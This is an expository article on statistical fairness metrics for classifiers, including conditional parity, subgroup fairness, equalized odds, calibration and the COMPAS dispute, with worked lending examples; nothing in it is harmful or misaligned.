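In the first version, the bank approves people with the same income at the same rate, and group A does better overall only because more of its members have higher incomes. In the second version, the gap reverses, and group B has the higher approval rate at both income levels. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. A similar effect contributed to a well-known gap between men's and women's admission rates at Berkeley in 1973, where women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

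Suppose the rows of the table stand for two neighbourhoods, north and south, instead of two levels of income. In the first version, the bank approves 80 percent of applicants from the north and 40 percent from the south, and three-quarters of group B live in the south. The numbers are the same, so conditional statistical parity still holds. But the bank may be judging applicants by neighbourhood because it wants fewer customers from group B. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes "algorithmic redlining", in which a lender limits minority applicants' access to credit by using coarse information such as neighbourhood and ignoring their individual credit histories.

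Conditioning on neighbourhood hides this discrimination because the analyst compares people only within each neighbourhood, while the discrimination happens between neighbourhoods. If everyone in group A lived in the north and everyone in group B in the south, no neighbourhood would contain members of both groups to compare. The bank could then refuse everyone in the south without violating the condition.

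Few features are clearly legitimate or clearly stand-ins. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that legitimate features uncorrelated with race are hard to find. Income is relevant to repayment, but it is also a partial stand-in for gender wherever men earn more. A credit rating may come from a biased rating system. Whoever chooses the features can therefore influence the result, and Makhlouf and colleagues warn that decision makers can use conditional parity to game the test. Grazioso and colleagues treat the choice as normative, like a court's decision about whether an employer had an objective justification for a practice that disadvantages one group.

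Conditioning on more features doesn't solve this problem. If the analyst conditions on everything except the protected attribute, the comparison includes only people who are otherwise identical. Any classifier that ignores that attribute then passes, even if it relies on neighbourhood. Reporting the gap between groups with and without conditioning at least shows how much of it depends on the chosen features.

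### Gaps in combined subgroups

As with base rates, parity between two groups doesn't guarantee parity within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2017) gives an example with two protected attributes, race and sex. In the version below, a lender has 200 applicants and approves only Black men and white women.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
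| White | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can refuse every Black woman and every white man and still show a difference of 0 in approval rates, both between men and women and between Black and white applicants. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to secure a result. It need not be deliberate, since standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data in their experiments.

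They propose *subgroup fairness*, which applies to every subgroup in a large class, such as all combinations of race, sex and age band. For each subgroup, the analyst multiplies its share of the population by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes if no result exceeds a chosen limit, γ (gamma). In the example above, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 0, compared with 0.5 overall, so their value is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With γ set at 0.05, the lender's classifier fails, even though the value for women as a whole is 0.

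Because the metric weights each gap by subgroup size, a large gap for a small subgroup gives a low value. If a lender approves half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of them, the value is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A one-percentage-point gap for a subgroup that makes up half the applicants gives the same value. In lecture slides, Foulds (2019) objects that subgroup fairness "punts on small groups", which are often the minorities most in need of protection. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives an unweighted version, which compares each subgroup's approval rate with everyone else's. By that measure, the gap for the 1 percent subgroup is about 0.51.

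Kearns and colleagues include the weight because rates for small groups are unreliable. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a classifier selects 4 of 7 men (57 percent) and 2 of 5 women (40 percent). Selecting one more woman would raise the women's rate to 60 percent and reverse the gap. The problem also affects real evaluations such as Narla's, in which the threshold tool failed to reduce the largest gap between groups in 5 of the 14 cases that began with a wide gap. All five results reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data.

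An analyst can't avoid the problem by demanding parity for every possible subgroup, because "the people this lender refused" is also a subgroup, with an approval rate of zero. The analyst has to include only subgroups that someone could define from protected attributes before seeing the decisions. There can still be a very large number of these, since ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations.

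Kearns and colleagues proved that searching such a class for an unfair subgroup is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the decisions from the protected attributes. In the example above, race alone or sex alone predicts the lender's decisions no better than a coin toss, but the two together predict them perfectly. A rule that predicts decisions well therefore identifies a subgroup with unusually high or low approval. No known efficient method is guaranteed to find such a rule, but ordinary learning algorithms often do. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression for this search on a dataset about communities and crime, and trained a classifier with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes. False positive rates require labels, but the same method works for approval rates, which do not.

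## What is gained by comparing decisions with outcomes?

Repayment data can reveal that a lender is lending only to group B's defaulters or choosing group B's borrowers by lottery. Metrics based on decisions alone miss both problems. In the first case, none of group B's repayers would get a loan, and in the second about half would, compared with 80 percent of group A's repayers.

Metrics that compare decisions with outcomes are all calculated from the four cells of the confusion matrix. An analyst can start from the outcome and look at which decisions people received, or start from the decision and look at what happened afterwards.

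### Starting from the outcome

*Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they are in. *Predictive equality* requires equal false positive rates, so people who would default also have the same chance whichever group they are in. *Equalized odds* requires both. The bank in the constructed example satisfies all three conditions, because it approves 80 percent of the repayers in each group (48 of 60 in group A and 32 of 40 in group B) and 30 percent of the defaulters (12 of 40 and 18 of 60). *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues) lists "separation", "error rate balance" and "disparate mistreatment" among the other names for equalized odds.

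Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to statistical parity. A classifier that makes no mistakes satisfies both, even when base rates differ, but so does one that reproduces the prejudiced clerk's records, if those records are treated as the true outcomes.

The choice between the two error rates depends on which mistake does more harm. In a medical example from Grazioso and colleagues, a classifier detects a disease in 90 percent of sick people in one group and 60 percent in another. Sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go undiagnosed, so equal opportunity is the natural test. When a positive decision means detention, the worst mistake is usually to detain someone who would not have reoffended, so predictive equality fits better.

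### Starting from the decision

*Predictive parity* requires the groups to have equal *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of people with a positive decision whose label is also positive. The PPV is 80 percent in group A, where 48 of 60 borrowers repay, and 64 percent in group B, where 32 of 50 do. *Conditional use accuracy equality* also requires equal *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The NPV is 70 percent in group A (28 of 40) and 84 percent in group B (42 of 50). The bank's decisions therefore fail both tests, although they satisfy equalized odds exactly.

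Grazioso and colleagues link the two approaches to different points of view. An applicant who would repay wants to know the chance of getting a loan, which is the same in both groups. A loan officer looks at people the bank has already approved, among whom borrowers from group B are considerably more likely to default.

| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
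| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Equalized odds | Both of these rates | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.30 |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | PPV and NPV | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.64 and 0.84 |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of correct decisions | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive | 1.00 | 0.44 |

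The bank narrowly fails *overall accuracy equality*. It judges repayers correctly 80 percent of the time and defaulters 70 percent of the time, so its accuracy is slightly higher for group A, which contains more repayers. A classifier can also be equally accurate for two groups and still discriminate severely. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of two men and two women, where one man and one woman would repay. A classifier that approves both men and neither woman judges one person of each sex correctly.

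*Treatment equality* compares the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong approvals across groups. In group A, the bank wrongly refuses 12 people and wrongly approves 12. In group B, it wrongly refuses 8 and wrongly approves 18, so its mistakes there more often favor the applicant. The ratio does not depend on the total number of mistakes, so a group with one mistake of each kind and a group with fifty of each would both have a ratio of 1.

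### Why predictive parity conflicts with equalized odds

The bank's mixed results follow from its base rates. Chouldechova (2017) expressed the connection as an equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. Then pN people have a positive label, so there are pN × TPR true positives. The other (1 − p)N people produce (1 − p)N × FPR false positives. By the definition of PPV, the number of false positives for each true positive is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

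(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the right-hand side is 0.6/0.4 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.30. For group B, it is 0.4/0.6 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8, which is also 0.30.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. To raise group B's PPV to 0.80 while still approving 80 percent of its repayers, the bank would have to approve 8 of the group's 60 defaulters instead of 18. The false positive rates would then be 30 percent for group A and 13 percent for group B.

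The conflict disappears if base rates are equal. In one of the four explanations for the labels, the bank had lost the files of 50 repayers in group B, and the group's true base rate was 60 percent, the same as group A's. If the classifier treats those people like the other repayers, restoring their files raises group B's true positives from 32 to 72 and leaves its 18 false positives unchanged. The PPV becomes 72/90, or 0.80, and the bank passes every test in the table.

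Classifiers that never produce a false positive are also an exception. Suppose a cautious bank approves half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters. Its false positive rate is 0 and its PPV is 1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity despite the different base rates. But its NPVs are 40/70 (57 percent) and 60/80 (75 percent), so it fails conditional use accuracy equality. Grazioso and colleagues proved that equalized odds and the general form of conditional use accuracy equality always conflict when base rates differ, for any number of labels, as long as at least one decision sometimes goes to people with every label. The cautious bank meets this condition because it refuses some repayers and all defaulters.

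### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known case of this conflict concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores with arrests over the following two years, counting scores of 5 or more as "higher risk".

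| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Re-arrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Not re-arrested, but labelled higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Re-arrested, but labelled low risk (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| Labelled higher risk and re-arrested (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Labelled low risk and not re-arrested (NPV) | 65% | 71% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, because a higher-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both races. Chouldechova found that the data supported both claims.

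Her relation shows how much of the gap in false positive rates corresponds to the difference in base rates. The ratio of people re-arrested to people not re-arrested, p/(1 − p), is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, or 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If PPVs and true positive rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, but it was 1.91 times as high. COMPAS had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants (72 percent against 52), which widened the gap, and a slightly higher PPV, which narrowed it.

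Equal error rates would have created a different problem. If Black defendants had had the same false positive and true positive rates as white defendants, about 70 percent of Black defendants labelled higher risk would have been re-arrested, compared with 59 percent of white defendants with that label. A judge would then have had a reason to take the label more seriously when the defendant was Black.

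Raising the cutoff for high risk doesn't remove the disparity. Some critics argued that ProPublica should have counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, but with that cutoff, ProPublica found that the false positive rate was three times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova also found substantial gaps in error rates across the range of cutoffs.

These gaps matter most when a label leads directly to a penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy with one penalty for low-risk defendants and a harsher one for high-risk defendants. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for two groups differ by the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label meant 60 extra days in jail, Black defendants who were not re-arrested would have spent about 13 more days there, on average, than white defendants who were not re-arrested.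 If the label led to extra help instead, the same gap could benefit the group with the higher false positive rate.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data raised the overall two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each of those rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Adding more re-arrested people with similar scores doesn't change the share of re-arrested people labelled low risk. ProPublica's main finding is therefore more reliable than the PPVs in its table, which are probably too high.

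### Can statistical parity and equalized odds hold together?

A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, because the bank approves a share TPR of the repayers and a share FPR of the defaulters. If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one approval rate from the other gives:

difference in approval rates = (p(A) − p(B)) × (TPR − FPR)

For the bank, this is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, exactly the statistical parity difference in the example.

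Bargh proved in 2026 that, with two possible labels and two possible decisions, the product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the bank approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than a lottery.

Bargh illustrates this with a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. Each cell below gives the rate for experienced workers, then for young workers.

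| Policy | Preselected | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| Equalized odds | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| Parity and equal opportunity | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| Parity and predictive equality | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

Only the lottery satisfies all the conditions. Otherwise, the bank can satisfy parity and either half of equalized odds, but not both halves. Researchers who have data only on decisions therefore cannot tell from approval rates whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds. Error rates can differ between groups when approval rates are equal, and a classifier with unequal approval rates can still satisfy equalized odds.

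With three or more labels, a useful classifier can satisfy both equalized odds and statistical parity even when the shares of the true labels differ between groups. Suppose a bank predicts whether people will pay on time, pay late or default. The true shares are 50, 20 and 30 percent in group A, and 30, 40 and 30 percent in group B. The classifier can't distinguish punctual payers from late payers. For each of these two types, it predicts "on time" for 60 percent, "late" for 20 percent and "default" for 20 percent. For defaulters, the shares are 10, 20 and 70 percent. Equalized odds holds because these rates are the same in both groups. Statistical parity also holds, with "on time" predictions for 45 percent of each group, because the groups differ only in a distinction that the classifier can't make. The classifier is still useful because it identifies most defaulters.

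Grazioso and colleagues worked out the general condition. The matrix M contains the probability of each prediction for each true label, and multiplying it by the difference between a group's label shares and the overall shares must give zero. They expect this to be very rare in practice. The label shares come from the population, while M changes with the type of classifier and even the random settings of a training run, so there is little reason for the two to match.

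### Gaps that cancel out

Equalized odds is a pair of conditions, but researchers often want a single number. The survey by Hort and colleagues gives this formula for it:

(FPR(A) − FPR(B)) + (TPR(A) − TPR(B))

The sum can be zero when both conditions fail. Suppose the bank still approves 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters in group A, but has poorer information about group B and approves 70 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters there. The gaps are −0.1 for false positives and +0.1 for true positives, so they sum to zero. As the survey defines it, average odds difference, the most common metric in the software engineering papers described earlier, is half of this sum, so it has the same fault. Grazioso and colleagues avoid this by reporting the largest absolute gap, which would be 0.1 here.

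Cancellation is particularly likely to hide a classifier that is worse at judging one group. Such a classifier tends to reject more of that group's repayers and accept more of its defaulters, which pushes the two gaps in opposite directions.

Hardt and colleagues show how to correct this kind of inequality after training by changing some decisions at random, at different rates in each group. The bank can't improve its judgement of group B without better information, so one way to equalise the rates is to make its decisions about group A worse. It would refuse 18 percent of the people in group A it had meant to approve, and approve 22 percent of those it had meant to refuse. Group A's true positive rate would fall to 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.70, and its false positive rate would rise to 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.40. Nobody in group B gains from this directly, but Hardt and colleagues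 argue that a lender that loses money through these random changes has an incentive to collect better data about group B.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Because of selective labels, a real bank with the same applicants as the constructed example would see only 48 repayments and 12 defaults in group A, and 32 repayments and 18 defaults in group B. It could compute the PPVs, 0.80 and 0.64, but none of the other metrics in the table.

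The bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its true positive rates are very uncertain. If none of the 40 people it refused in group A would have repaid, the true positive rate for that group is 48/48, or 100 percent. If all of them would have, it is 48/88, or 55 percent. For group B, the range is from 39 to 100 percent. The bank's records are therefore compatible with equal opportunity and with a large gap in either direction.

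Testing a new classifier on past borrowers can also give a misleading result. Suppose the new classifier approves 36 of the 48 known repayers in group A and 24 of the 32 in group B. Both shares are 75 percent, so the classifier seems to satisfy equal opportunity. The test leaves out the people who would have repaid but were refused, 12 in group A and 8 in group B. If the new classifier would approve 9 of those 12 but none of those 8, the real true positive rates are 45/60 (75 percent) and 24/40 (60 percent). The bank could learn this by lending to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, but it would have to accept the losses, since 28 of the 40 refused applicants in group A would default.

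Pretrial data have a milder version of the problem. People in jail have little opportunity to be arrested again. If a judge detains someone because of a high COMPAS score, that person may go two years without a new arrest and so count as a false positive, even if the score was accurate.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

Even with complete data, unequal error rates do not show that a bank applied different standards. In their Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) give an example in which a bank knows everyone's exact probability of repaying and lends to anyone with at least a 75 percent chance. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent in the first group and between 50 and 100 percent in the second.

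The false negative rate is the share of repayers who fall below the threshold. For the first group, it is 0.75² / 1² = 0.56. For the second, it is (0.75² − 0.5²) / (1² − 0.5²) = 0.42. The bank makes the same decision for people with the same chance of repaying, yet repayers in the first group are more likely to be refused. Many people in that group each have a low chance of repaying, but together they account for a large share of its repayers.

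To equalise the false negative rates without changing the rule for the second group, the bank would have to lower its threshold for the first group to about 65 percent. It would then lend to someone in the first group with a 70 percent chance of repaying and refuse someone in the second group with the same chance.

Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*. A threshold affects people at the margin between approval and refusal, but an error rate also averages over people far from it. Predictive parity has the same weakness. Suppose a bank approves equal numbers of people in group A with a 65 percent and a 95 percent chance of repaying, for an average of 80 percent. In group B, it approves only people with an 80 percent chance and refuses those with 65 percent. The PPV is 0.80 in both groups, but the bank holds group B to a higher standard.

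Some researchers take this as a reason to check thresholds instead of error rates. Their argument is convincing if the probabilities are as accurate as possible, as they are in the lecture notes. In practice, a group's estimated probabilities can also be low or bunched together because the bank has poor information about its members, and better data might identify many applicants who would repay but are now refused. A gap in error rates is worth investigating in either case, but it does not reveal the cause.

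### More than two classes or groups

Many decisions have more than two possible results. A lender may sort people into prime, subprime and high-risk tiers, and a hospital may sort patients by urgency. Analysts often reduce such a problem to two classes by comparing one class with all the others combined. In 2026, Grazioso and colleagues published versions of the main metrics that keep all the classes and allow any number of groups, including groups defined by combinations of traits such as sex and race.

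A multiclass version of equalized odds compares each kind of mistake separately, which matters because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a lender correctly classifies half of the true subprime borrowers in each of two groups. In the first group, it classifies 35 percent as prime and rejects 15 percent as high risk. In the second, it classifies 5 percent as prime and rejects 45 percent. Comparing only "subprime" with "everything else" gives a true positive rate of 50 percent for both groups, even though subprime borrowers in the second group are three times as likely to be rejected.

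The extended metrics take the largest gap across all classes and all pairs of groups. Predictive parity becomes stricter than usual because it requires predictions of every class to be equally reliable across groups. With two classes, this stricter version is the same as conditional use accuracy equality.

The researchers used random forests, a standard type of classifier, to test what the two-class approach hides. For one test, they divided people in the Adult income dataset into three classes: low income with less education, low income with more education, and high income. The table shows the gaps between men and women for a three-class classifier and for three separate classifiers that each distinguished one class from the other two.

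| Metric | Three classes | Low income, less education | Low income, more education | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.323 | 0.024 | 0.345 | 0.261 |
| Equalized odds | 0.334 | 0.070 | 0.336 | 0.156 |
| Predictive parity | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.124 |

An analyst who happened to choose the first class would find almost no difference in selection rates, but choosing the second would give a gap of more than 0.3. The two-class results were usually too low, but in the high-income comparison the accuracy gap was more than three times the three-class figure. In a second dataset, on whether university students dropped out, remained enrolled or graduated, the two-class approach understated one predictive parity gap by 0.40 and overstated one accuracy gap by 0.16.

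This understatement arises partly because the new metrics take the largest gap across several classes, which can't be smaller than the gap for any one of them. When the researchers kept the three-class classifier for the Adult data and merged classes only when measuring fairness, the largest of the three statistical parity gaps was 0.323, the same as the three-class result. An analyst who reported all three comparisons would have missed nothing on that metric. The loss was more serious on the student data, where the same procedure gave equalized odds gaps of 0.40 to 0.45, compared with 0.61 when the metric kept all three classes. The groups in that test combined gender with international status, so some may have been small, and the largest of many gaps tends to be too high when the underlying rates are unreliable.

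## What do predicted probabilities add?

A bank that approves everyone with a score above 0.5 makes the same decision for an applicant scored 0.51 as for one scored 0.99. The decision shows only which side of the threshold a person is on. The exact score matters if the bank later moves its threshold or also uses the scores to set interest rates.

The eight counts in the constructed example fit many different sets of scores, including these two:

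- The *pooled score* gives everyone the bank approved the repayment rate of all approved applicants, 80/110 or 0.727. Everyone it refused gets the rate of all refused applicants, 20/90 or 0.222.
- The *group-specific score* uses each group's own rates. Approved applicants get 0.80 in group A and 0.64 in group B, and refused applicants get 0.30 and 0.16.

The table gives the share of each group that the bank would approve at three thresholds.

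| Threshold | Pooled score | Group-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 50% |
| 0.5 | A 60%, B 50% | A 60%, B 50% |
| 0.7 | A 60%, B 50% | A 60%, B 0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, both scores produce the decisions in the example, so every metric that uses decisions has the same value for both. If the bank became more cautious and raised its threshold to 0.7, its decisions would stay the same with the pooled score, but with the group-specific score it would reject everyone in group B.

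The bank would have to know each applicant's group to use the group-specific score. US law bars lenders from using characteristics such as race in credit decisions, as Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) note in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*.

### Calibration

*Calibration within groups* requires that, in every group, a share s of the people scored s have a positive label, or P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g. The group-specific score meets this condition by construction. The pooled score violates it, because 80 percent of the people scored 0.727 repay in group A and 64 percent in group B. A loan officer who knew this would have reason to trust the same score less when the applicant came from group B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses this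 incentive to justify the condition.

*Equal conditional frequencies*, also called *test fairness*, is a weaker condition. People with the same score must be equally likely to have a positive label in every group, but that likelihood need not equal the score, so the condition suits scores that are not probabilities, such as the 1-to-10 scale of COMPAS. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call this condition "calibration" in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, so the term's meaning varies between papers. They point out that a score equal to one minus the true probability would satisfy the condition, although a bank that relied on it would lend to the worst risks first.

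Either condition can reveal a score that is too high or too low for one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that among people with a COMPAS score of 7, more than 60 percent of men reoffended but fewer than 50 percent of women did. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. COMPAS doesn't use sex as an input, and women reoffend less than men with similar criminal histories, so a judge who took the scores at face value would be too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for men and women for this reason.

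Passing is less informative than failing. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved that, under reasonable conditions, a score with close to the best possible accuracy also comes close to satisfying equal conditional frequencies. Developers can therefore pass without trying to be fair. COMPAS can fail for sex because its other inputs don't make up for the missing information.

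### Balance

*Balance for the positive class* requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in every group. *Balance for the negative class* requires the same for people with a negative label. These conditions extend equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates from decisions to scores.

The pooled score satisfies both. In each group, 80 percent of repayers have a score of 0.727 and 20 percent have 0.222, for an average of 0.626. Defaulters average 0.374 in each group. With the group-specific score, repayers average 0.700 in group A and 0.544 in group B, and defaulters average 0.450 and 0.304. If interest rates depended on this score, repayers in group B would typically pay higher rates than repayers in group A.

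Repayers in two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates at a particular threshold. Suppose all the repayers in one group have a score of 0.6, while half of those in another have 0.9 and half have 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves every repayer in the first group and only half of those in the second.

### Metrics that cover every threshold

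A *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label has a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative label, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the score separates the two labels perfectly, and 0.5 means it ranks people no better than chance.

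Comparing the AUC of each group, as analysts often do, can hide a large disparity. In the loan example, the AUC is 0.75 in both groups for both scores. These AUCs compare people only within their own group, but applicants from different groups compete for the same loans. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposed the *xAUC*, the probability that a person with a positive label in one group outranks a person with a negative label in the other. With the group-specific score, a repayer from group A outranks a defaulter from group B 94 percent of the time, but a repayer from group B outranks a defaulter from group A only 56 percent of the time.

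Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern when they trained a model on the COMPAS data. When the model compared a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60 percent of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81 percent of the time. A second training method, which optimises rankings directly, produced almost the same gap. AUC alone might suggest that the first model served Black defendants better, because its AUC was slightly higher for them (0.74) than for white defendants (0.70).

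A score can have an xAUC gap without being biased. The group-specific score has one because it accurately reflects group A's higher base rate. The xAUC measures which group is disadvantaged by ranking errors, whatever the cause.

Two related metrics can change for reasons other than bias. Pinned AUC measures how well a score ranks people in a sample that combines one subgroup with the wider population. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that it can change when the mix of labels changes, even if the bias stays the same. ABROCA measures the area between two groups' ROC curves, which can differ even when the areas under them are equal. Random variation can only increase ABROCA. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) reports a median of 0.08 in simulations with 100 test cases and no real difference between groups.

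Statistical parity can also be measured across all thresholds. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) averages the gap in approval rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The paper proves that this average equals the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between the two groups' scores, the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. The average is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions. For the pooled score, the gap is 0.10 at thresholds between 0.222 and 0.727 and zero elsewhere, so the average is about 0.05. For the group-specific score, the average is 0.20.

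| Metric | Pooled score | Group-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Fails | Passes |
| Balance, positive class | A 0.626, B 0.626 | A 0.700, B 0.544 |
| Balance, negative class | A 0.374, B 0.374 | A 0.450, B 0.304 |
| AUC within each group | A 0.75, B 0.75 | A 0.75, B 0.75 |
| xAUC (repayer's group first) | A over B 0.75, B over A 0.75 | A over B 0.94, B over A 0.56 |
| Parity gap averaged over thresholds | 0.05 | 0.20 |

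Like ordinary statistical parity, the averaged gap can be computed without outcomes, but it gives every threshold equal weight, including those nobody would use. A bank that would only set its threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 would have a gap of 0.10 with either score. The average also changes if the bank rescales its scores without changing anyone's rank. Franks and Miroshnikov describe a variant that is unaffected by such rescaling because it weights thresholds by how many people have scores near them. They also describe a general form in which the analyst chooses the weights.

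### Why calibration conflicts with balance

The two scores in the table fail opposite tests. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that every score fails at least one of calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class, unless the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

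The proof adds up the scores in each group. Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. If ten people have a score of 0.8 and the score is calibrated, eight of them repay, and their scores also add up to 8. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of repayers, pN. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Then:

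(1 − p)N × x + pN × y = pN

Dividing by N and rearranging gives:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so x must equal both 1.5 × (1 − y) and 0.67 × (1 − y). That is possible only if y is 1 and x is 0, so every repayer must have a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and the bank can satisfy all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though that score would be useless for choosing borrowers.

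Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The first step of the proof also implies a minimum parity gap for any score that is calibrated within groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, and the average score also equals the group's approval rate averaged over all thresholds. The parity gap averaged over thresholds is therefore at least as large as the gap in base rates, which is 0.20 in the loan example.

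The theorem allows a calibrated score to give equal error rates at a particular threshold. The group-specific score is calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves 80 percent of repayers and 30 percent of defaulters in each group. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows when such scores exist and uses its method to remove the error-rate gaps from COMPAS while keeping it calibrated. The decisions still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova's relation requires, and the error rates can become unequal when the threshold changes.

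Some researchers think calibration should take priority. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who predicts the weather in two cities a year ahead. For ten winter days, the forecaster gives a daily chance of rain of 80 percent in one city and 20 percent in the other. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts could hardly have been better, since nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance. But they violate balance, because the sunny days had a forecast of 80 percent in the first city and 20 percent in the second.

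The example is persuasive for weather a year ahead because no better information exists. But a bank can often find out more about an applicant. If it hasn't tried, applicants who would repay but get low scores have a stronger complaint than the mayor.

### An accounting identity

In practice, most scores violate all three conditions to some extent. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derived an equation that connects the sizes of the violations. It applies to scores that are *globally calibrated*, meaning that a share s of all the people scored s have a positive label when the groups are combined:

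weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

Each part of the equation has an exact definition:

- *Imbalance* is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same label. There is one term for repayers and one for defaulters.
- *Miscalibration* is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. There is one term for each score.
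- The *weight* of a term is the share of all applicants it covers, multiplied by group A's share of those applicants and by group B's share. Terms count most when they cover many people and both groups are well represented.
- *Mean squared error* is the average of (Y − S)², with Y equal to 1 for repayment and 0 for default.
- The *difference in group prevalence* is group A's share of repayers minus its share of defaulters.

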